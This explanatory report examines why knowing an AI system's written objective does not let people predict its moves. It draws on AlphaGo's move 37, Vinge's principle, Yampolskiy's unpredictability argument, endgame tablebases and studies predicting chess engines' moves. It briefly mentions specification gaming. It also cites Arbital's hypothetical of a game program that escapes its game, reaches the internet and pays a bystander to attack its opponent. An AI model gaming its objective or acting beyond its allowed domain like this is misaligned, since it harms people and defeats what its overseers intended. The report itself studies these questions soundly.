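# Knowing an AI system's objective without being able to predict its actions

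## What is a written objective, and what happened at AlphaGo's move 37?

A written objective is a goal or scoring rule that an AI system's designers specify explicitly and that anyone can read, such as winning a game, shortening the running time, or proving a theorem. Many systems with a written objective are searchers, which means they generate a large number of candidate actions or solutions, score them, and keep the best. People who build searchers have often been unable to predict the solutions their systems found, even though they could state the goal exactly.

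The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles.

### The move

AlphaGo played black in game two, on 10 March. With move 36, Lee put a lone white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally below that stone. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, giving the opponent territory along the side and the attacker influence over the centre. Players normally do this closer to the edge, because a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent a wider strip, which conventional teaching considered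 too much territory to give up. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that AlphaGo also turned away from a group of stones on the lower half of the board to play there.

One commentator called the move very strange and another took it for a mistake. Michael Redmond, a professional player and the English-language commentator, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, as if someone had relayed the wrong point. Lee left the room and took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, said, "It's not a human move." He had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then joined the team as an adviser. According to Google's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), both players used up their two hours and went into overtime. Lee resigned after move 211, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

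*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a repost of a Wired article, reports that David Silver, who led the project, had no more insight into the move than anyone else in the building when AlphaGo played it. He was sitting in a control room with AlphaGo's running forecast of the result on one screen and disagreeing commentators on the others. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, also relied on Go professionals to tell him what his own program had done. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) quotes him after the game describing "quite beautiful moves, according to the commentators".

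### The objective and the two networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later, stronger version played in Seoul.

Under AlphaGo's written objective, a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and every position before the end of the game scores 0. The size of the win doesn't affect the score, which explains some odd-looking play. Suppose AlphaGo can choose between a line that wins by 20 points with 80% probability and a line that wins by 1.5 points with 99% probability. Their expected scores are 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the narrow win is the better choice. Later in game two, commentators first took AlphaGo's move 167 for a blunder. One professional suggested afterwards that slack moves like this were better read as a sign that AlphaGo had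 already won.

The objective scores only finished games, and no computer can play out every possible game to count the wins. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences. AlphaGo therefore uses two neural networks. A policy network narrows the search to a few plausible moves, and a value network shortens it by estimating the winner without playing to the end (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*).

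The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, adjusting it each time to raise the probability of the move the human had played. On positions not used in training, its top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then trained a copy to win games against past versions of itself instead of imitating human moves. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

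The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of the expected result. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised their outcomes, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. This brought the errors to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

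In the middle of a game, the written objective affects AlphaGo's choice of move only through estimates of how likely each move is to lead to a win. Anyone can read the rule "+1 for a win", but that isn't enough to work out why AlphaGo rated one point on the board above another at move 37, because the rating depended largely on what a trained network had learned.

### One simulation, step by step

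AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by running repeated guided simulations from the current position. Each node in the tree is a position, and each branch is a move. For every branch, the program stores a prior probability P (from the policy network), a visit count N and an average value Q. Each simulation has four stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the branch with the highest Q + u, where the bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N). It does the same at the next position, for the other player, and so on until it comes to the edge of the tree. The bonus favours moves that humans would consider and shrinks as a move collects visits.
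2. **Expansion.** Once a branch has had enough visits, the program adds the position behind it to the tree. The policy network runs once on that position and supplies a P for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network gives the new position an estimate v. Separately, a small and crude policy plays both sides at high speed to the end of the game, and this rollout yields a result z of +1 or −1. (The crude policy matches human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it needs two microseconds for a move where the full network needs three milliseconds.) The program blends the two numbers into V = (1 − λ)v + λz. An even blend, λ = 0.5, played best, and it won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.
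4. **Backup.** The program adds one to N for each branch on the path and works V into each branch's average Q.

When the time for the move is up, AlphaGo plays the move from the current position that has the most visits.

A toy calculation shows how a move with a tiny prior can still be chosen. Suppose there are only two moves, a favourite with P = 0.5 and an odd one with P = 0.0001, and their Q values start equal. The favourite takes all the early simulations, and its bonus falls as 0.5 / (1 + N), while the odd move's bonus stays at 0.0001. The two bonuses are equal when N reaches 4,999, so the odd move gets its first visit after about 5,000 simulations. (The full formula multiplies both bonuses by the same growing factor, which doesn't change the crossing point.) If the value network rates the resulting position clearly higher, the odd move then has the higher Q, and later simulations go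 to it. It must still overtake the favourite's lead of about 5,000 visits before time runs out. The arithmetic is messier with a few hundred legal moves, but the prior still determines how soon the search first visits a move, after which further visits depend on the evaluations.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the game, Silver went back to the control room and looked up the figures for move 37. AlphaGo had assigned a probability of one in ten thousand to a human playing it. Hassabis likewise wrote on Google's blog after the match that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, also speaks of the chance "of a player selecting that move".

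Later accounts sometimes omit that the figure describes human play. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, an overview on the company's site, gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". That figure is a prior, the P of the selection stage, and it comes from the network that imitates people. It does not imply that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play the move, or that it played the move by chance. Silver and colleagues used that network for the priors, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player, because the search worked better with it. They guessed that this was because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves.

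At move 37 there were about 325 empty points on the board, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked this one about thirty times as often as the network's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a human player. The network had, in effect, learned that people avoid the spot. People do sometimes play such moves, though. Lee won game four largely through his move 78, for which Hassabis's post gives the same 1 in 10,000 figure. The network's 57% accuracy covers only its top-rated moves, so it doesn't show whether people really play moves rated at 1 in 10,000 that rarely.

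DeepMind has given no figure for how likely AlphaGo was to play move 37. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post that works through the published design, concludes that it was not inevitable. A second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, might never have come across such positions in self-play and so might never have learned to value them. Even the same trained program draws its rollouts at random, and the published description doesn't guarantee that the value network evaluates every legal move even once. The post is an outsider's reconstruction, not an experiment, but the point about retraining seems hard to dispute. It means that the objective and the training recipe together did not determine the move, which is a separate question from whether a person could have worked it out.

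### How good the move was

DeepMind has always rated move 37 highly. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

The main developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, reports that the evaluations of stronger, modern engines change little over move 37 and the moves right after it, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both sides had other moves about as good. Professionals who reviewed the game at the time were closer to this view than to the move's later reputation. An Younggil called the move "rare and intriguing" and Lee's answer "exquisite", and thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk, who commentated in Korean, attributed Lee's defeat to mistakes he made in overtime.

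Go engines are a better guide to the quality of move 37 than anyone who was in the room, because they play more strongly and are impartial. Their analysis indicates that the move was good but probably did not win the game. It may have unsettled Lee, which an engine cannot measure. The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, whereas a network trained on human games gave it 1 in 10,000. How surprising a move is therefore depends a great deal on who, or what, is predicting it.

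### Actions, outcomes and side effects

Asking whether AlphaGo was predictable can mean asking about its next action, the final outcome, or its side effects, which are any changes the system makes along the way that its objective does not score. In game two, the answer is different for each.

The outcome was the easiest to foresee, at least once play was under way. Hassabis said that AlphaGo's own estimate had pointed to victory from about the midpoint of game two, when the professionals could not tell who was ahead. The outcome was harder to predict before the match. Lee expected to win in a landslide, and Hassabis wrote in his post that the 4–1 result surprised DeepMind too. Predicting that a program will win requires knowing how strong it is, as well as knowing that it is trying to win. AlphaGo's estimates during play were also fallible, since the program held a strong position for the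 first half of game four and lost.

Side effects in Go include the margin of victory, the stones a player gives up and the shape of the final board. DeepMind could not have listed these in advance either, but it did not need to, because only the result matters in Go and nobody is worse off when AlphaGo abandons a group of stones. In most other tasks, some of what the objective leaves unscored does matter. A search can then end in specification gaming, which means scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats the intended objective, meaning what the designers wanted the written one to capture.

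AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, even though they had chosen its objective and written its code, knew the rules of Go completely, and could see the whole board. "We have no idea what moves it will come up with," one of them told Wired, describing how the system normally worked. Vinge's principle implies that they should have expected this. It holds that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, since one could then do as well oneself.

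## Why can't the moves be worked out from the objective?

People routinely predict each other's actions from their goals. If a guest who wants tea walks into the kitchen, the host can guess, without knowing anything about the guest's brain, that the guest will fill the kettle. The same method ought to work even better on a machine with a written objective, since nobody has to guess the goal.

### The case for prediction

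In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent traces the electrical inputs through the circuits. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the machinery, treats the computer as having goals and information, and asks which move would be most rational. Dennett thought the first method hopeless in practice, and the best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to use the second, so a human player's best hope was the intentional stance.

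He also listed ways it could fail. The opponent may not know what information the computer has, the goals may not single out one best move, or the opponent may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. The last problem was minor in 1971, because strong human players could still beat every program. It is the main problem in predicting any engine that plays better than people.

Researchers who study goal inference, meaning how an observer works out what someone wants from what they do, have since turned the intentional stance into a formula. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) and *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) both use it. The probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in situation s is

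P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action for reaching the goal, for instance minus the number of steps in the whole route, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best action. Suppose one action leads to the goal in four steps and the only alternative takes six, so their values are −4 and −6. With β = 1 the formula gives the shorter route a probability of 88%, and with β = 3 it gives 99.8%.

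To use the formula, an observer must first find the values Q, which requires planning. The Baby Intuitions model finds them by solving the agent's planning problem. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, point out that planning is often intractable, so they assume an agent that plans with limited computation. They tested their model on a game called Block Words, in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. If the stacker has put *i* on top of *n* and *k*, "pink" looks likely. If the stacker then puts *t* on top of *p*, "pink" looks unlikely, because that would be a wasteful step towards it. The observer can reason this way because both the observer and the stacker can easily plan how to stack the blocks.

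By their accounting, knowing the goal saves an observer much of the work of simulating the agent. The computation needed grows as G × B × T, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the maximum number of search steps per action and T is the number of actions. In Block Words, G was between 145 and 807, the number of English words that the available blocks could spell. An observer who already knows the goal has G = 1, but the remaining B × T is as much computation as the agent used for its own planning. The model matched human guesses best with B = 100, whereas a game engine may examine thousands or millions of positions before each move.

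The size of the budget can also change which action the agent takes. In an example from *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), an agent normally goes to an orange star, but settles for a blue one when finding the orange star requires a harder search. Someone who knew the agent's preferences but not its budget would have wrongly predicted that it would go to the orange star.

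To apply the formula to a chess engine, an observer needs the value of each legal move, and the engine runs its search to estimate those same values.

### Vinge's principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty in fiction. He thought the important story would be the sequel to his "Bookworm, Run!", about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying something similar, which the editor John Campbell rejected in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know everything such a character would do, an author would have to be as intelligent as the character.

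Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, applied the point to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped to found, gives the argument. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance, though they could still be confident that it would try to win. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than people has to give up the ability to foresee its exact moves.

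The argument would apply equally to a club player trying to predict a grandmaster, but Arbital limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictors working without a machine's help.

A surprising move also doesn't show that a program is skilled. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all its possible strategies. Greater intelligence can cause this, but so can searching a part of the space of strategies that people find hard to think about, even if the program is a worse player than they are overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be understood in this second way. It was therefore reasonable for the commentator to take AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, because weak programs also play strange moves.

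### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the principle into a proof by contradiction. It concerns superintelligence, which Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines as a system smarter than any person. The steps are these:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
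3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The conclusion follows if "accurately" means getting every decision right, at least where being smart is a matter of making good decisions. But if it means getting most decisions right, step 3 fails, because someone who makes most of the same decisions can still do much worse overall. For example, a chess player who matches an engine for 59 moves and then gives away the queen usually loses. Yampolskiy claims only the stricter version, since he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently" and allows that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

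"Smarter" is also vague. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) marks the proof as not rigorous and adds the query "definition of superhuman?" A system could be smarter overall than every person and still make many decisions that anyone could predict. In chess, "stronger" has a clear meaning because players can be compared by their results, so we can calculate how many wrong predictions the argument implies a weaker player must make.

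### A minimum error rate

The following derivation is original to this report. Suppose a person, the copyist, plays many games against a deterministic engine, starting from many different openings and playing White in half of the games. On each turn, the copyist predicts the move the engine would make in that position and plays it. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Let T be the number of moves the copyist makes in a game, and let ε be the copyist's average error rate in predicting the engine's moves, measured on the positions the engine reaches when it plays against itself.

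1. Against itself, the engine scores 0.5 on average.
2. Until the copyist makes a first wrong prediction, the game is identical to one that the engine would play against itself.
3. The chance of at least one wrong prediction in T moves is at most Tε, because the chance that any of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.
4. A wrong prediction costs the copyist at most one point, the difference between a win and a loss. The copyist's average score is therefore at least 0.5 − Tε.

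If the copyist loses every game, the average score is 0, so Tε must be at least 0.5. In games of 60 moves, ε is then at least 0.5/60, or one error in 120 moves. The copy-its-moves argument therefore doesn't rule out that a person could foresee 99% of an engine's moves and still lose to it every time.

The minimum is higher for engines that tend to draw against themselves. If every game of self-play ends in a draw, every game that the copyist loses must contain at least one error, and the minimum doubles to one in 60. The minimum is lower when the copyist is closer to the engine's strength. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91. A copyist rated 400 points below the engine would therefore score about 0.09, and the minimum is (0.5 − 0.09)/60, or one error in roughly 146 moves. For a gap of 100 points,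 it is about one in 430.

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. The bound has roughly that form, since the minimum error rate rises in step with the gap in score. But over 60-move games the general minimum never exceeds 1%. Actual error rates could be many times higher and can only be found by measurement.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a well-known bound of this kind for machines that learn by copying an expert, but theirs grows with T², while this one grows with T. They allow a penalty of up to 1 at every step, so a single early error that takes the learner into unfamiliar situations can lead to penalties for the rest of the task, up to a total of about T. In chess only the final result counts, so one error loses at most one point however early it comes. Both bounds use an error rate measured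 in situations that the expert gets into, which doesn't show how well the copyist will predict after going wrong.

### Foresight by running the program

An engine's moves are hard to foresee because working them out takes so much computation; chance plays little part. A deterministic program gives the same move every time it runs on the same position. So does a program that uses random numbers, if it starts from the same seed and calculates in the same order. Anyone with a second copy can therefore find the next move by running it. Running the copy amounts to following the program from what Dennett calls the design stance. A reader of Arbital's page on the principle objected, for the same reason, that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper.

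The objection is correct but of little practical help. Suppose a program examines a million positions before it moves, and a person needs one minute for each. Predicting a single move would take the person almost two years without a break. A second computer could do it in reasonable time, but it would have the answer before the first only if it started earlier or ran faster. A person who plays the moves suggested by a second copy of the engine does play as well as the engine, which is how people cheat at online chess. This is consistent with the principle, which is about what someone can predict without a machine.

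To predict the moves without doing the whole search, a person would need a shortcut for finding their values. Yampolskiy cites two results that seem to exclude shortcuts, including computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of certain programs except by running them. Vinge's principle implies only that someone who found a complete shortcut, and could use it unaided, would become as strong as the engine. It does not show that any particular engine can be predicted only by running it.

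Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. The theorem covers programs that run forever, but a chess engine has to move before its clock runs out. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent us from predicting a particular engine's next move by running it.

### Where people can foresee the moves

Arbital's exception is tic-tac-toe, a game small enough for people to play perfectly. A perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, and a more intelligent opponent has no better moves with which to surprise that person. (Several moves are often equally good, so an exact prediction also requires knowing how the program breaks ties.) The exception holds only while the program is confined to the game. A program that can act outside it has many more options, and Arbital gives the example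 of one that turns its own transistors into a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

Even in complicated games, some moves are easy to predict. A chess player in check may have only one legal reply, which anyone can predict without knowing the objective. In other positions, only one of thirty legal moves keeps the queen, and a competent player will expect that move. Moves like these help explain how a weaker player can predict a good share of an engine's moves.

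Solved games, meaning games or parts of games for which someone has computed perfect play, seem to belong on the list too, but it matters who has the solution. A person can hold the whole solution to tic-tac-toe in their head. For other solved games, the solution exists only as a very large file, and people can hardly predict perfect play any better than before it was computed.

### Perfect play in chess endgames

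Chess endgame tablebases are files of this kind. A tablebase lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and records whether it is a win, a draw or a loss, usually together with a distance to the win. Programmers build one by working backwards:

1. They mark every position in which the defender is already checkmated.
2. They mark every position in which the attacker can reach one of those in a single move.
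3. They mark every position in which all of the defender's moves lead to positions already marked as won for the attacker.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, one move further from mate each time, until no new positions turn up. The positions that remain are not wins for the attacker.

Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the tables for those positions have to exist first. To play, a program looks up each position it can reach with its next move and picks the best one. The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are about 420 trillion legal positions with seven pieces, according to *Op1*, a post from the free chess site Lichess, and the compressed files take up more than 18 terabytes.

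Tablebases help to test whether AlphaGo's moves were surprising because it relied on neural networks whose workings nobody could read. A tablebase contains no network, and nothing in it comes from training or estimation. Its objective is exact, its play is provably optimal, and the method for building it can be described in four short steps.

In 2012, tables computed at Moscow's Lomonosov University revealed a seven-piece position in which White can force mate in 549 moves and no faster. White has a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2013) describes the winning line. On move 6 White promotes the pawn to a knight instead of a second queen, because the knight gives check and the queen would be lost. White then manoeuvres until move 509, when it wins a rook for the knight. White wins a second piece 30 moves later and mates ten moves after that.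 During the line, Black's king moves between corners, edges and centre, and White's king visits all but 12 of the 64 squares.

Haworth's figures show how often the objective determines the move. At 13.2% of White's turns, only one move keeps the win. At a further 72.9%, several moves win but only one leads to the quickest mate. The objective "win" therefore fixes White's move at about one turn in eight, while "mate as quickly as possible" fixes it at 86% of turns. The exact objective can also change which move is best. Different tablebases minimise the number of moves to mate, to the next winning capture or promotion, or to the next capture or pawn move, and they can recommend different moves in the same position. Lichess notes that the last rule, which pushes pawns as early as possible, does not always look natural to human players.

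Even when the objective leaves exactly one correct move, that move can be hard to find. Haworth had the chess program Fritz 10 defend Black's side of the 549-move position. Fritz had a clear objective but could not search deeply enough to find the best defence. It looked 14 half-moves ahead and had complete tables for endings with up to five pieces. It held out long enough to claim a draw under the rule that allows one after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, but then lost a knight on move 53 and was mated on move 66. Perfect defence would have lasted 483 moves longer.

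Human players have trouble with much shorter endings. At the 2013 World Cup, a knockout tournament for leading grandmasters, 55 games reached a position with seven pieces, and Haworth lists six in which the players missed the correct result. Players lost two drawn positions and drew three winning ones, and one player lost a winning position, possibly through a slip of the hand. On move 62 of one game, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had only one winning move and played a different one. Fatigue no doubt contributed, since these were tense games at the end of long sessions. But more time does not always help. In a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that drew, and Lichess reports that analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly.

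Seeing the right moves does not make them easy to understand. *Frederic's chess tales (Material)*, a memoir from the chess software company ChessBase, calls the play of these endgame programs "completely incomprehensible". Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a further degree of difficulty, where people could not recognise a winning strategy even if someone showed it to them in advance. In Arbital's example, someone from the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand running river water over the walls, but would see nothing useful in a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. A chess player who watches the 549-move mate, by contrast, already knows every rule that makes the moves work, but can't see the consequences of those rules hundreds of moves ahead.

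Longer study can sometimes uncover the ideas behind a win, even one of more than a hundred moves. The five-piece ending of two knights against a pawn has wins that last 115 moves, and the endgame theorists Alexei Troitsky and André Chéron analysed it in depth long before computers could. Tablebases later confirmed much of their work, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). Finding such ideas becomes harder as pieces are added, with the longest mates taking 262 moves for six pieces and 549 for seven.

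*Eight-piece tablebases*, an interim report on Chess.com, found a longest win of 400 moves in the 15% of pawnless eight-piece endings computed by then, which suggested that the lengths were levelling off. Some people had expected wins of more than 1,000 moves. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed endgames for two decades, has since gone through all the pawnless eight-piece endings and found a longest win of 584 moves, counted up to the next winning capture or promotion. The seven-piece record by that measure is 517. Complete eight-piece tables would cover about 38,000 trillion positions. Lichess has published 63 tebibytes of Bourzutschky's tables, which cover 1.3% of those positions, including about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games. It describes the full set as "not on the horizon".

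## How often can a strong engine's moves be predicted?

In theory, a player could lose every game to an engine while wrongly predicting only about one in 120 of its moves. Researchers have since measured how often people and trained networks correctly predict an engine's moves, and found error rates many times higher, though many of the errors are harmless.

### Accuracy and surprise

The simplest measure is top-move accuracy, the share of positions in which the predictor's first choice is the move the player goes on to make. It ignores how confident the predictor was, and it treats a second choice that proves correct as a plain failure. A finer measure is surprise in bits. If the predictor gave the played move a probability of p, then

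surprise = −log₂ p

A move with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so someone with no idea which to expect would average about 4.9 bits of surprise per move.

The network that imitated human players gave AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is about 13.3 bits of surprise. A recent KataGo network gives the same move a probability of about 25%, or 2 bits.

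### Human moves as a baseline

Most of this research concerns human moves, and it gives a baseline for judging predictions of engines. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) sorted Lichess games into nine bands by player rating, from 1100 to 1900. It excluded the opening moves, which players often memorise, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 test positions in each band.

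"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" tested two strong engines as predictors of human moves. Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, combined a deep search with hand-written rules for scoring positions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself. The paper also introduced Maia, a set of networks with a design like Leela's, each trained on human games from a single rating band.

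Stockfish chose the human's move 33–41% of the time and Leela up to 46%, while the best Maia network reached 52.9%. Each Maia network did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead made it weaker but no better at predicting weak players. Among the versions of Stockfish, the strongest was best at predicting players of almost every level.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. They grouped the results into three levels of player:

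| Predictor | Rated up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

They also report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network. Perplexity is the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor equally uncertain, so 4.07 corresponds to about 2.0 bits of surprise per move. (The paper calls the perplexity itself "bits", but an average surprise of 4.07 bits would be little better than guessing at random.)

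Accuracy has risen slowly since. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on whole games, treating each game as a sentence and each move as a word. On 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, Allie matched 55.7% of the players' moves. Maia matched 51.6%, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not built to play chess, matched 53.7%. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matched 57.1% on the same positions.

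Six years of work on predicting human moves has raised accuracy from just over 50% to 57%. It can't approach 100% because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. This limit doesn't apply to a deterministic engine, which always makes the same move in a given position.

### Predicting an engine by choosing a move oneself

If Stockfish chooses the same move as the human player in 41% of positions, then players who expected Stockfish to choose the same move as them would be right 41% of the time. For players rated over 2000, this method would have correctly predicted Stockfish's move 44.6% of the time and Leela's 47.8%. These players were choosing their own moves in timed games, so someone trying to predict the engine, with more time to think, could probably do better.

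A strong engine can still often fail to predict another strong engine's moves. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison, the strongest Leela chose the same move as Stockfish did when searching 15 half-moves deep in 47% of positions. The Maia network trained on players rated about 1900 matched Stockfish in 46%, although those players would have had no chance of beating either engine.

Shallower searches by Stockfish itself did not always predict its moves much better. A search one half-move deep chose the same move as the 15-half-move search 45% of the time. Agreement was 47% at 5 half-moves, 63% at 9, and 69% at 11. So someone who used Stockfish's own scoring rules and search method, but stopped four half-moves early, would predict the wrong move in almost a third of positions.

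### A network trained to copy Stockfish

The largest attempt to predict an engine comes from Google DeepMind. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, asked whether a network could reproduce Stockfish's judgements without looking ahead. They published their data as a benchmark called ChessBench, which they built and used as follows:

1. They downloaded 10 million Lichess games and extracted about 530 million different positions.
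2. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took about 8,864 days of engine time, spread over many machines.
3. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in large language models, to reproduce the estimates. A network takes a position and a move, and gives a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chance.
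4. To choose a move, the network scores every legal move once, and the program plays the one with the highest expected winning chance. It never examines the opponent's replies.

The test positions came from 1,000 games played in a different month. About 15% of these positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from early in the game.

In smaller experiments, a network with 9 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) that learned from Stockfish's scores for every legal move picked Stockfish's top move 63.0% of the time. A network that learned only which move Stockfish preferred did so 56.7% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason for the difference may be the amount of data, because scoring every legal move gave the first network about 30 times as many training examples.

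In the first version of their paper, the networks trained on all 10 million games had an accuracy of 64.2% with 9 million parameters, 68.5% with 136 million and 69.4% with 270 million. Almost doubling the size from 136 to 270 million parameters raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The largest network correctly predicts Stockfish's move 69.4% of the time, but foreseeing a whole plan requires predicting several moves in a row. If the network's errors were independent, it would predict five consecutive moves about 16% of the time and ten less than 3% of the time.

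The network still plays at grandmaster level, with a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. In a tournament among programs it rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish it learned from rated 2711. That 412-point gap implies an expected score of about 8.5% against Stockfish. A predictor can therefore be good enough to beat nearly every human player and still lose heavily to the engine it predicts.

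In a small experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, giving Stockfish more time per move did not make its moves harder for a network of fixed size to predict, at least over the range tested. They made training sets in which Stockfish had between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds for each move, then trained and tested a separate 9-million-parameter network on each. Ten times as much time should make Stockfish stronger, but the prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.0%. Perhaps longer searches give steadier scores, which are easier to learn.

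Stockfish 16 is no longer the current version. Monroe and colleagues cite a test in which Stockfish 17 was about 46 Elo points stronger. Most of the work published since ChessBench has focused on predicting people's moves or improving how well networks play, so ChessBench's 69.4% remains the most useful single figure for how well a network can predict Stockfish's moves.

### What search adds to a network's first guess

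Engines modelled on AlphaZero contain a policy network that predicts their own moves. In AlphaZero and Leela, this network learns from the engine's own search, whereas AlphaGo's learned from human games. The engine plays against itself, running several hundred simulations before each move, and records the share of the search's visits that each possible move received. Training then adjusts the network to predict those shares from the position alone. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which supply new training data.

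The network's first choice, before any simulations, is therefore a trained guess at what the search will choose. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) measured the accuracy of such guesses in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. They trained a small network, with 6 million parameters, on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. On games it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the search's choice 59.27% of the time. At that size, doubling the number of parameters added about 1.5 percentage points. Monroe and Chalmers explain that the highest possible accuracy is well below 100% because Leela's self-play involves some randomness and many positions have several best moves.

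Comparing a program's strength with and without search shows how much the wrong guesses weaken its play. The chess ratings below come from the tournament in the later version of the paper by Ruoss and colleagues. The KataGo ratings are published estimates on a Go scale, so they can't be compared with the chess ratings. The last column is calculated from the gap in Elo.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Simulations per move | Network's expected score against the full program |
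|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 400 | 1.8% |
| Leela (chess) | 2292 | 2858 | 400 | 3.7% |
| KataGo (Go) | about 2738 | about 4500 | 512 | about 0.004% |

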